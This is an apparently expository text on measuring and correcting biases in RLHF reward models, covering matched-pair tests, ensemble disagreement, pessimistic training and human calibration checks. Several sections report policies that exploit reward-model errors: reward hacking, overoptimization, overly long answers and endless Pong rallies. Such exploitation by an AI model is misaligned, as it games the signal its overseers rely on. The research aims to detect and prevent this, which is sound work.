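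A preference model learns any feature that helps it predict the labels, whether or not that feature was the reason for them. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork data. When only one response was formatted as a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. The raters may have liked the jargon itself or the expertise that often came with it. Ordinary comparisons can't separate these explanations, because the two responses also differ in many other ways.

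Matched pairs can isolate the effect of a single feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues made pairs of responses that were meant to differ in only one of five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery of the user, or vagueness. A language model first rewrote a response to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The test compares the two rewritten versions because, if it compared the exaggerated version with the original, only one of them would have any side effects of machine rewriting.

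The researchers made 100 pairs for each feature, and three people judged each pair. Four reward models, two built on Gemma and two on Llama, scored the same pairs. All four had been trained on the Skywork data. The researchers calculated how often the models scored the exaggerated version higher, and how often the models' choices differed from the majority human judgment.

The features produced quite different results:

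- **Structure:** The models preferred the list in 89.5% of pairs, but people preferred it about as often. The models and the majority made different choices in only 12.6% of pairs.
- **Jargon:** The models preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people.
- **Length:** The models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, and people in 33.7%.
- **Vagueness:** The models preferred the vaguer version in about 61% of pairs, and disagreed with the majority on more than half.
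- **Flattery:** The models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did, yet disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of pairs.

The models' preference for lists and their tolerance of jargon would look much the same in a seed study, since every copy would learn both from the data. Only the comparison with people shows that the preference for lists was mostly right and the tolerance of jargon was mostly wrong. A team needs both measures because, as the flattery result shows, a model and a group of people can each choose the flattering version half the time without choosing it in the same pairs.

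### How to read a matched-pair test

Counting how often a preference model favors a feature can make a small bias look large. Suppose a model has correctly learned that people prefer lists 65.5% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a list then adds 0.64 to a response's score. If two responses differ only in that one uses a list, the model always scores the list higher, even though it predicts that only 65.5% of people would choose it. A majority of three people would choose the list in about 73% of such pairs, so an accurate model would seem to exaggerate the human preference, with 100% against 73%. To avoid this problem, a team should also compare the model's average predicted probability with the share of individual votes for the list.

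This effect does not explain the results for length and jargon. Most people rejected the exaggerated versions, so an accurate model should have chosen them even less often than people did, but the reward models chose them much more often.

Human judgments in these tests can be very noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues measure agreement among the three people by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. People choosing at random between two responses would average 75%. The scores were 71.9% for length, 74.1% for flattery, 77.3% for jargon, 80.7% for structure and 85.7% for vagueness. So for length and flattery, the majority vote on any one pair is weak evidence of what most people would choose, and even an excellent model would often disagree with it.

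The overall rates are more reliable than the verdicts on single pairs. If people had no preference about length, the majority would choose the longer version about half the time, give or take 10 percentage points. The majority chose it 33.7% of the time, well below that range. The jargon result is even stronger. The vagueness judgments agreed best with one another, but the researchers made them themselves because the questions needed expert knowledge. Since the researchers knew what the experiment was testing, a repeat with independent experts would be useful.

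It is also hard to change only one feature of an answer. In the paper's example for length, the short answer says that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one adds technical terms such as "cortisol" and a recommendation of 30 minutes a day. A person or a model might prefer either answer for reasons other than length. Before collecting votes, a team should have someone read the pairs and discard those that differ in other important ways.

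Matched pairs can vary the question instead of the response. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, paired similar questions that have different answers, such as what RAM and ROM stand for. "Random Access Memory" is right for the first and wrong for the second. Reward models built on the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA chose the right answer 53.6% of the time, averaged over four kinds of task, compared with 50% for guessing. Three people voting on 100 examples chose it 82.8% of the time. These models are old, but the test is still useful because a model that scores only style cannot pass it.

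Shen and colleagues also checked whether each answer scored higher with its own question than with the other question, which happened 49.4% of the time. This is much weaker evidence of error. Bradley–Terry training leaves an arbitrary constant in the scores for each prompt, so a model could rank the answers to every prompt perfectly and still fail this second test.

### Does changing the data remove the error?

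If the preference data caused an error, changing the data should reduce it. Bharadwaj and colleagues made new training pairs by adding the unwanted feature to the rejected response and keeping the original preferred response labeled as better. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each feature, sometimes along with a few hundred ordinary comparisons.

The models' disagreement with the human majority fell by about 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. For length it fell by only 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from an 18-point fall to an 11-point rise. The models chose the longer version less often, but the human majorities are noisy, so it is hard to tell whether individual choices improved. Disagreement rose by about 4 or 5 points for structure and flattery, which the models had not favoured more than people did, though these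 rises were also within the margin of error. A team should therefore test a feature against human judgments before training a model to dislike it.

Average accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. A team that relied on it would have missed both the original errors with jargon and vagueness and the improvement after retraining.

Benchmarks can reward the same shortcuts as the training data. *UNMASK* (2026) looked for superficial features that predict the correct answers in *RewardBench 2*. In the safety questions, apologetic refusals almost perfectly predicted the preferred response, with an odds ratio of 161. The labels are correct, since these questions call for a refusal, but a model could score well by recognizing an apology without judging whether the request was harmful. Length and formatting were the main clues in the questions that test whether an answer is on topic.

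Correcting one feature may also shift the problem to another. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that reward models rely on several features that overlap with one another and with quality, so a policy that can no longer gain from one may exploit another. Its list of biases in current reward models includes overconfidence, redundant whitespace and invented supporting details. After each correction, a team should repeat all its matched-pair tests, including those the model had already passed.

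### Finding features that nobody has listed

A matched-pair test can find only the errors that someone thought to test for. Scoring every one-word answer to a question is one way to find others. Christian and colleagues (2025) found that reward models systematically gave low scores to words for some groups of people, including Jews and Black people. One Gemma-based model scored "blacks" about as low as "killers" as an answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. Christian and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness may have caused the low scores. If the responses in the preference data that mention these groups are often abusive, a model can learn to penalize the mention as well as the abuse.

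Shared errors can also be found by looking at where a reward model disagrees with people. *RewardExplainer* (2026) starts with 50 preference pairs and generates possible explanations for a reward model's scores on each pair. It keeps an explanation only if the model disagreed with a clear human preference on that pair, and if editing the responses in both directions changes the scores as the explanation predicts. The editing test is needed because an explanation can sound convincing without describing what the model responds to. Fifty pairs will reveal common errors but can easily miss rare ones, since an error that affects one pair in a hundred would be absent from the sample about 60% of the time.

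A team can also select natural pairs instead of rewriting responses. *BiasReducer* (2026) takes 1,000 pairs from a public collection of votes on chatbot answers. In each pair, one response is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much formatting, but the person preferred the shorter one. This avoids the side effects of rewriting, though the responses also differ in content. A model that always favours short answers would get a perfect score, and Fein and colleagues found that some newer reward models do penalize wordiness too much. The team should therefore also test pairs in which people preferred the longer response, and compare the two error rates.

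### Labels that the model did not learn

The errors so far came from things a preference model learned too well. A model can also fail to learn some of its training labels. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) measured this with a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 pairs of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. It compared two small reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. The earlier model was trained on three other datasets, and the later one on those three and the Anthropic data.

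The earlier model agreed with 57% of the Anthropic labels. The later one agreed with 74%, so it contradicted 26% of the labels in its own training data. Revel and colleagues then used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, to assess the helpfulness and harmlessness of each response. The table shows how often its assessment supported the human label.

| Earlier model | Later model | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo supported the human label |
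|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with label | Agreed with label | 48% | 86% |
| Contradicted label | Agreed with label | 26% | 74% |
| Contradicted label | Contradicted label | 18% | 34% |
| Agreed with label | Contradicted label | 8% | 47% |

Many of the labels that the reward models contradict may be mistakes or close calls. When both reward models disagreed with the human label, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with that label only a third of the time. Because annotators disagree with one another, even a model that always predicts the majority choice would contradict some labels.

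But GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with the reward model doesn't prove that the reward model was right. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference between the responses in 73% of pairs, so the percentages in the last column describe only the other 27%. Revel and colleagues also suggest that language models may have similar standards of helpfulness that differ from people's. In that case, GPT-4 Turbo would agree with the reward model's errors.

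The reward model made some errors of its own. When another language model reworded 1% of the pairs while trying to keep their meaning, agreement with the labels fell from 74% to 71%. The odds of a new contradiction rose by about 13% when the rewording made the preferred response less positive in tone.

Revel and colleagues did not vary the seed, but a seed study would make their measure more useful. A team can separate the training pairs whose labels every copy contradicts from those whose labels only some copies contradict. Where copies differ, chance in training affects whether the model learns the label. Where every copy contradicts the label, either the label is unusual or all the copies have failed in the same way. To find out which, the team can give new raters a random sample of the pairs that every copy contradicts, without showing them the original labels. If most of the new raters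 agree with the original label, the copies share an error. If most agree with the copies, the original label was probably noise.

### What each change can reveal

The tests work best in combination, because each one changes some possible sources of error and leaves others fixed.

| What the team changes | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | Answers that depend on chance in the last training stage | Errors from the base model, the comparisons or the raters |
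| Sample of comparisons | Answers that depend on which comparisons the team happened to collect | Habits found throughout the comparisons |
| Raters, with the same pairs | Habits of one group, such as choosing longer answers when in a hurry | Habits that both groups share, and errors from the base model |
| Base model | Biases from one model's pretraining, including a preference for its own family's text | Which base is right, biases that the bases share, and errors from the comparisons |
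| One feature in matched pairs, with human judgments | Whether the model gives that feature too much or too little weight | Features that nobody tested, and mistakes by the people judging the pairs |

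## Whether disagreement between reward models warns of error

Human judgments can expose errors that every copy of a reward model shares, but no team can collect judgments for every response. If the copies disagreed most where they were most often wrong, their disagreement would warn of likely errors with less human work. People could then check the disputed responses first, and policy training could lower those responses' scores.

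### Disagreement between models and disagreement between people

A reward model's predictions of which response people prefer can be uncertain for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data. With preferences, this mostly means that people disagree with one another, and collecting more comparisons won't make them agree. A model trained on few answers about tax law has epistemic uncertainty about them. A model trained on millions of votes still has aleatoric uncertainty about whether someone will prefer a funny birthday poem to a sentimental one.

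The spread of an ensemble is an attempt to measure the epistemic part. Suppose each copy gives a probability p that a person will choose response A, and the average over copies is p̄. If we record the person's choice as 1 for A and 0 for B, its predicted variance is p̄(1 − p̄), which splits exactly into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = variance of p across copies + average of p(1 − p)

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty in reward models, treats the variance across copies as epistemic uncertainty and the average of p(1 − p) as aleatoric uncertainty. If five copies all predict that people are evenly divided (50%), the epistemic part is zero and the aleatoric part is 0.25. If they predict 10%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 90%, the average is still 50%, but the epistemic part is 0.128 and the aleatoric part is 0.122. New labels could show which of these differing predictions is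 right, but would add little when every copy predicts 50%.

Both parts are calculated from the copies' own predictions, so an error the copies share can make both too small. In the earlier example, five copies all predict 95% when people are evenly divided. The formula gives an epistemic uncertainty of zero and an aleatoric uncertainty of about 0.05, while the real variance of people's choices is 0.25. The copies lack knowledge that better data could supply, but the spread of their predictions doesn't reflect this because it measures only the part of epistemic uncertainty that changes with whatever the team varied between copies.

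### A test with known probabilities

Disagreement between reward models is hard to check against ordinary preference data, because most pairs have a single label, which may come from someone in the minority. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, avoided this problem by replacing people with an oracle, a reward model trained on a full set of human comparisons of summaries. They treated its predictions as the true probabilities and drew labels from them at random. If the oracle gave a summary a 70% chance of being preferred, the label had a 70% chance of favoring that summary, and a perfect model would predict 70%.

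They then trained ensembles on part of this simulated data. Every member started from the same pretrained language model with a new random scoring layer, and fine-tuning changed the whole network. Each member trained on its own random selection of about half the comparisons. For each test pair, Gleave and Irving calculated the variance of the members' predicted probabilities and measured error as the KL divergence between the model's prediction and the oracle's.

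Disagreement between the reward models predicted error only weakly. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.25, with three models in the ensemble, to 0.36, with 42. Disagreement therefore accounted for at most 13% of the variation in error (0.36 squared). Giving each model its own selection of comparisons made no significant difference compared with changing only the scoring layer.

Suppose a team sends the 10% of comparisons with the greatest spread to human reviewers. If the relationship between the ranks has the usual bell-curve shape, a correlation of 0.36 means the reviewers will see about a quarter of the worst 10% of errors, compared with a tenth in a random sample of the same size. The test also counted any bad habit the oracle learned from its human raters as correct, so errors of that kind could not lower the correlation.

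Gleave and Irving also tested spread in active learning, where a model helps to choose which examples people label next. From 92,858 comparisons of Reddit summaries with their human labels hidden, the algorithm repeatedly drew 16 at random and revealed the label of the most promising one, until it had 4,096 labels. Choosing the comparison with the greatest spread produced a reward model no more accurate than choosing at random. Choosing the comparison with a predicted probability closest to 50% didn't improve accuracy over random choice either. Gleave and Irving suspect that this method tends to pick pairs on which people are divided, where one more label adds little information.

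Gleave and Irving attribute the weak results to the shared pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs relatively few labels because it keeps each copy close to a model that already represents language well, but this also keeps the copies close to one another. They suggest pretraining several smaller models instead of one large one. They did not test this, but it is consistent with the later finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that reward models differ more when their pretraining seeds differ. Gleave and Irving's experiments covered only summaries, where random selection may be harder to beat than on a more varied task.

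### Choosing what to label in games and robotics

Disagreement was a better guide in earlier, simpler settings. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots by learning from human choices between clips one or two seconds long. They used three reward predictors, each trained on its own bootstrap sample of the comparisons. They sampled ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and collected labels for those on which the predictors disagreed most.

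By Gleave and Irving's count, this method reduced the number of labels needed in about three quarters of the tasks. Christiano and colleagues more cautiously called the variance "a crude approximation" of what they wanted to measure, and found that selecting by it gave worse results than random selection in some tasks. They write that the algorithm would ideally choose the question with the most valuable answer. But the predictors may disagree strongly about a clip that has little bearing on how the program should behave.

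Two differences between the studies could explain why disagreement worked better here. Christiano and colleagues' predictors did not start from one pretrained language model, so they had more room to diverge. The tests that compared disagreement with random selection also used simulated labels, which always favoured the clip with the higher true score, so nearly all the uncertainty was epistemic. Because the studies differ in both ways, comparing them can't show how much the shared pretrained model contributed to Gleave and Irving's weaker result.

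The same tests show a limit of ensembles. When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start of training, the learned reward captured only part of the task. In the game Pong, some programs learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. Averaging several predictors did not prevent this, because none of them had labels for the behaviour that emerged later.

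### Predictions that are confident and wrong

*RewardUQ* tests four newer methods on larger models. One attaches 20 small networks to a frozen language model and measures the spread of their scores. Another trains eight sets of low-rank adapters, which are small additions to a language model's weights. The third, dropout, runs one fine-tuned model 20 times, each time switching off a random part of its final representation. The fourth, a Bayesian linear layer, uses the training data to calculate how uncertain the weights of a single scoring layer are.

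Each method produces a score for a response and an interval around it. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two responses do not overlap. For example, if one response's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.1 and the other's from 0.2 to 1.0, the model confidently predicts that the first is better. The "confident false" rate is the share of all comparisons in which the prediction is confident but wrong. A team would miss these errors if it sent only uncertain cases to human reviewers.

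To rank the methods, *RewardUQ* combines confident successes and confident errors in one score. If a is the model's accuracy, the version it uses is

ranking score = confident true rate / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − confident false rate / ((1 − a) + 0.2a)

Suppose a model is right on 80% of comparisons and confident about most of them, with a confident true rate of 60% and a confident false rate of 5%. Its ranking score is 0.71 − 0.14 = 0.57. If the confident false rate were 15%, the score would fall to 0.30. At this accuracy, a confident error lowers the score by more than twice as much as a confident success raises it.

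*RewardUQ* trained the methods on three preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench, using Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The Bayesian layer had the highest ranking score in most settings, but it fell behind the 20 small networks on one dataset. The base model's size and earlier training mattered most. Methods that kept the base model frozen did much better when it had already been tuned as a reward model on about 26 million comparisons. Larger models brought diminishing returns in the ranking score, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. As size increased, the confident false rate fell more slowly than the confident true rate rose.

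This suggests that a team will often gain more from finding a better base model than from changing how it measures uncertainty. But a base model that has learned from millions of comparisons may also have learned their biases, and every scoring layer attached to it will use the same representation.

Intervals around separate scores can also exaggerate how much copies of a reward model disagree about which of two responses is better, because a copy's scores for the two often rise or fall together, as in Banerjee and colleagues' study. *RewardUQ* reduces this problem in its two ensemble methods with a training term that pulls scores towards zero. Measuring how much the gap between the two scores varies across copies avoids the problem.

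### Lowering the score when copies disagree

Developers can also use spread during policy training, by lowering the scores of responses the reward models disagree on. This is called pessimistic or conservative training. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three rules for combining the scores of several reward models. The mean applies no penalty for disagreement. The worst-case rule uses the lowest score, so a response scores well only if every model rates it highly. The third rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. Some teams subtract the standard deviation instead, which is in the same units as the scores.

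Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that one formula connects these rules. They imagine an adversary who can change how much weight each copy gets in order to make the average score as low as possible. The adversary pays a cost for this, equal to β times the KL divergence between the new weights and equal weights. The adversary's best choice is to weight each copy in proportion to e^(−r/β), where r is its score, so the copies with the lowest scores count most. Adding the cost to the reweighted average gives

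pessimistic score = −β × ln(average of e^(−r/β))

When β is very large, changing the weights costs so much that they stay equal, and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes

pessimistic score = mean − variance / (2β)

This is the variance penalty, with its strength set by β. Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β equal to λ, the strength of the KL penalty on the policy, so that developers have one fewer number to tune. They note that the two serve different purposes and need not be equal.

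Suppose five copies of a reward model score two answers to the question about the shirt. The long answer that reaches $35 gets 2.1, 2.0, 2.2, 2.1 and 2.1. A correct answer written in an unusual style gets 1.0, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 3.0. The table shows the combined scores.

| Rule | Long, wrong answer | Unusual, correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.10 | 2.30 |
| Lowest score | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 2.03 | 1.26 |
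| General formula, β = 1 | 2.10 | 1.89 |
| General formula, β = 0.1 | 2.08 | 1.16 |
| Mean minus variance/(2β), β = 1 | 2.10 | 1.76 |
| Mean minus variance/(2β), β = 0.1 | 2.08 | −3.08 |

Only the mean selects the correct answer. The pessimistic rules all select the wrong one because the copies agree on its score. The penalty for disagreement would have been useful if the copies had agreed on the correct answer's score and disagreed on the wrong one's. The rules can't distinguish these cases because they use only the scores.

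None of the rules reduces an error that all the copies share. If every copy overrates a response by 1.5 points, the mean, the lowest score and the result of the general formula (for any β) all rise by 1.5, while the variance stays the same. When the spread is zero, the penalty disappears and every rule returns the common score. Pessimistic training can therefore steer a policy away from one copy's mistakes and towards mistakes that all the copies make. This may have happened in Dai and colleagues' experiment, where a penalty for disagreement did not stop the policy from writing answers close to the maximum length.

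In the bottom row of the table, where β = 0.1, subtracting variance/(2β) gives the correct answer a score of −3.08, even though the lowest score from any copy was 1.0. Hahami and colleagues warn that the normal approximation can be far too pessimistic when β is small. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few copies. With five copies, the estimate's typical relative error is √(2/4), or about 71%, and reducing that to 10% would take about 200 copies. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance formula for small ensembles, because other features of the distribution are even harder to estimate and the general formula is very sensitive to a single low score when β is small.

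Uncertainty alone does not justify lowering a response's score when reward models disagree. Hahami and colleagues show that a Bayesian calculation without an adversary would instead raise the score, to mean + variance/(2β) if scores are normally distributed. The reason to penalize disagreement is that policy training tends to favor responses that the reward model overrates.

### How well pessimistic training works

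Coste and colleagues tested the three rules with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labelled the training comparisons and later measured the true quality of the policy's answers. Each ensemble consisted of five smaller reward models, with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Its members learned from the same data and differed only in their seeds, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the comparisons. Coste and colleagues also ran a version with 25% of the labels reversed at random, to imitate disagreement among annotators.

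In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles of the 44-million-parameter models improved the final gold score over a single model by about 30% when labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. Averaging the models' scores worked well with clean labels but led to overoptimization with noisy ones. The worst-case rule and the variance penalty avoided overoptimization in both cases.

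Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the pessimistic rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. A KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with almost no loss of quality. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as strong, and the policy improved much less. Going from three to four ensemble members improved results noticeably, but adding a fifth made little difference.

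These are the most favourable results for pessimism in language models, partly because of the experimental design. Reversing labels at random adds noise, which an ensemble can reduce, but it doesn't add a bias that all the members share. The gold model also produced both the training labels and the final scores, so any bias it had was not counted as error. Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human comparisons, found that the plain mean usually did about as well as the pessimistic rules.

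Results from 2026 are mixed. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) compared a variance penalty with ordinary reinforcement learning on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and following general instructions. The penalty used three reward models, each smaller than the single model used in ordinary reinforcement learning, so that the total size was similar. The table shows how often another model, acting as judge, preferred the policy's response to a reference response. Some of the figures come from one training run. The last column is for the paper's own method.

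| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | One reward model | Three models, variance penalty | Robustness weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
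| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

On instructions, ordinary reinforcement learning made the policies worse, and the variance penalty kept them close to where they started. On summaries, ordinary training helped, but the penalty reduced the gain and made the smallest policy worse than it was before training. The smaller reward models may have been part of the problem, although Ono and colleagues report that larger ones did not improve the penalty's results with the smallest policy.

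Their own method needs only one reward model. In the type of reinforcement learning they used, the policy writes several responses to each prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. For each response, they calculate how far the weights of the scoring layer would have to move before the response crossed that average:

robustness = |score − group average| / distance between the response's representation and the group's average representation

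Training then gives less weight to responses that a small change could move to the other side. This method outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning in five of the six settings, but it did not prevent collapse when the KL penalty was very weak. Like an ensemble, it can also miss a response that the reward model overrates by a wide margin, because such a response can look very robust.

The strongest positive result from 2026 comes from a much simpler setting. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) reduced rewards when an ensemble of value estimates or a group of simulated annotators disagreed. This cut incidents of reward hacking by up to 93.6% in tests that included grid worlds and simulated robots. The method assumes that the reward's error has a limit that increases with uncertainty, and a large error shared by the whole ensemble would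 break this assumption. Lowering rewards when annotators disagree is also a choice about values. If 60% of people love an answer and 40% dislike it, the disagreement may accurately reflect their preferences, and a policy trained to avoid such answers will favour bland ones.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a more conservative setting at one stage of training can lead to more reward hacking at the next. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter policy directly on preference comparisons, using three settings that differed in how close they kept the policy to its starting point. They then applied reinforcement learning with an ensemble of three reward models and checked the policies' answers to school mathematics problems. Their measure of cumulative reward hacking rose from 31.1 at the least conservative setting to 43.0 at the middle one and 145.8 at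 the most conservative.

This is weak evidence against penalizing disagreement between reward models. The experiment varied how closely the policy stayed to its starting model and included no penalty for disagreement. Three results would also fall in this order by chance one time in six. The measure counts only the moments when normalized reward exceeded normalized accuracy, and for most of the training accuracy was higher.

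### Averaging the weights instead of the scores

An ensemble of five reward models takes about five times as much computation to score each response as one model. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, reduce this computation by merging several reward models into one. They fine-tune the models from the same pretrained model, with different data orders and slightly different training settings, then average each weight across them.

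Averaging weights usually works for models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, because their weights stay close enough together. Networks trained separately from scratch do not stay close enough, and because networks are not linear, the average of two good ones could be useless. On comparisons of new summaries, averaging the weights of two models was about as accurate as averaging their scores, and slightly more accurate in some cases. Ramé and colleagues attribute the advantage to how models memorize mistaken labels. Each run memorizes them differently, so averaging the weights weakens what is particular to one run and keeps what the runs have in common.

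In tests, a policy trained with the averaged model beat one trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. The large language model that judged the comparisons had also labelled the training data, so this figure can't reveal errors in those labels. Averaging more models also delayed the collapse in the policy's true quality.

Weight averaging preserves what the runs have in common, including any error they share. It requires the runs to start from the same pretrained model, so it can't use the variety that separate pretraining seeds provide. It also produces only one score, with no spread to serve as a warning. A team that uses weight averaging for policy training needs to keep the original models to monitor their disagreement.

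### Using spread to find unfamiliar inputs and direct human review

A wide spread between reward models' scores can be a useful sign that a policy is producing unfamiliar responses. When Coste and colleagues trained a policy on the mean score of five reward models trained on clean labels, the variance between the models almost tripled. A team can measure the spread on held-out comparisons and set a threshold that only 1% of them exceed. If 10% of the policy's new responses exceed it, the reward models are probably scoring responses unlike those they learned from.

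Such an alarm can work even when the copies share an error. The five copies described earlier add between 0.20 and 0.30 points for every extra 20 words. The standard deviation of this bonus across the copies is 0.04 for 20 extra words and 0.40 for 200. Subtracting the standard deviation removes little of the bonus, but the tenfold increase in disagreement is a clear reason to investigate the responses.

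A steady spread between reward models' scores is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong than a growing spread is of error, especially if training penalizes disagreement. In Coste and colleagues' experiment with noisy labels and a variance penalty, the spread rose by only about 20%, yet some overoptimization remained when there was no KL penalty. The policy had learned to avoid responses on which the reward models disagreed, so their disagreement could no longer reveal much about its remaining faults.

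Before using spread to decide what people review, a team should check how well spread predicts error on human labels. The team can take several hundred pairs of responses from the current policy, calculate the spread of the score gap across the ensemble for each pair, and sort the pairs into five groups by spread. It then collects several new human votes on each pair and plots the average error in each group against the spread. The team can measure error as the squared difference between the ensemble's average predicted probability that people prefer the first response and the share of voters who chose it.

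This measure needs a correction for the small number of votes, because otherwise the model would seem to be wrong on pairs where people merely disagree. If people are evenly divided and five of them vote, the share of votes for one response has a variance of 0.25/5 = 0.05, so even a perfect prediction would have an average squared error of 0.05. The team can remove this noise by subtracting s(1 − s)/(m − 1) from each pair's squared error, where s is the share of votes and m is the number of voters.

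If error is close to zero in the low-spread group and rises with spread, the team can concentrate its reviewers on the high-spread cases. If error is about the same at every level of spread, choosing cases by spread is no better than choosing them at random. If error is already high in the low-spread group and rises from there, spread is still useful for deciding what to review first, but the team can't skip review when the copies agree, because they share many errors.

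The team should also check whether spread helps predict error beyond what the average prediction already shows. Copies often disagree about the winner when their average is near 50%, and a single model can already identify many of those cases. Comparing pairs with similar average predictions shows whether a larger spread still goes with a larger error. If it doesn't, training several copies may not be worthwhile for detecting errors.

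The team should use some of the review budget to label a random sample of cases where the copies agree, even if the plot looks good, because these labels can reveal errors the copies share and help correct them. The team should also repeat the check after each substantial round of policy training, because the relationship between spread and error can change as the policy's responses change.

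## How to check a preference model against new human judgments

Preference models trained with different seeds can all share an error, so a team has to compare its model with people's judgments to find out whether it is right. Existing held-out comparisons are a weak test because they come from the same raters as the training data and contain the same kinds of prompt and response. A stronger test uses new prompts, new responses and new raters.

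### Designing the test

The team should first write down whose judgment counts and how carefully those people should judge. Raters comparing the two answers about the $40 shirt need time to do the sum if the target is what shoppers would prefer after checking the arithmetic, but not if it is a shopper's first impression. The definition also determines whom to recruit. For example, a team building a tax assistant for three countries learns little from raters who all live in one of them.

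The team then draws prompts at random from the requests its system will receive, leaving out any that appear in its training data. *RewardBench 2* took about 70% of its prompts from unpublished conversations between people and chatbots, and checked for overlap with twenty widely used tests.

The responses should include outputs from several training stages of the policy that the preference model will be used to train. Especially useful pairs match the response that the model scores highest, out of 16 or 64, with a random response to the same prompt, because the highest-scoring responses are more likely to be overrated. If the model gives these top-scoring responses an average 90% chance of beating the random ones, but people choose them only 65% of the time, the model overrates the responses it scores highest, even if it is accurate on random pairs.

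Several people should judge each pair without seeing the model's scores, one another's answers or the name of the system that wrote each response, since any of these could sway them. Software should also shuffle the order of the two responses, so that a habit of choosing the first one doesn't favour either system.

Results need to be broken down by type of case and group of raters, because accuracy can fall sharply in one category while the average barely changes. In *VERA* (2026), further training of an 8-billion-parameter language-model judge reduced its accuracy on safety questions from 81.4% to 50.4%. Its average over six subjects fell only from 66.9% to 65.2%, because accuracy on the other five improved. A 14-billion-parameter version lost 24 points on safety while its average rose slightly.

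### Checking the probabilities as well as the choices

To check calibration, the team groups comparisons by the model's predicted probability and counts people's choices in each group. Where the model gives the first response a 77% chance, people should choose it about 77% of the time. Preference datasets usually mark one response as chosen. If the team plots the probability the model gave to that response, every prediction above 50% is right by definition, so the plot can't reveal overconfidence. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) point out this problem in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* and avoid it by entering each pair in both orders and recording whether the first response won.

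Their experiments also show why accuracy alone is not enough. They trained four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four preference datasets, then repeated the training with 30% of the labels reversed at random. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. If a share q of people prefer a response, the reversals change that share in the labels to 0.3 + 0.4q, which stays on the same side of 50%. For example, a 77% preference becomes a 61% preference. A model that learns the 61% preference perfectly still picks the preferred response, but the score gap between the two responses shrinks from 1.2 to 0.44, which would give reinforcement learning a much weaker signal.

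On one dataset, the average calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086 with the noisy labels because the predictions moved towards 50%. The lower error isn't evidence that the model learned anything from the noise, since a model that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated when the order of each pair is random, but is useless for predicting which item people prefer. A team therefore needs to report both measures.

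### How many comparisons

If a model has accuracy a on n independent comparisons, the 95% margin of error is

±1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n)

At 70% accuracy, 500 comparisons give a margin of error of about ±4 percentage points, and 2,000 give about ±2. Halving the margin takes four times as many comparisons.

A seed study on one fixed test set does not measure the uncertainty that comes from sampling the comparisons. Suppose ten copies of a model answer the same 500 comparisons, and their accuracies have a standard deviation of half a point. If the sample includes too many easy pairs, all ten copies will score too high, and the spread between them will not change. At 70% accuracy, the standard error from sampling 500 comparisons is 2.05 points. Adding the seed variation of one copy raises this only to √(2.05² + 0.5²) = 2.11 points. A team that reports "70%, give or take half a point" has therefore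 left out most of the uncertainty.

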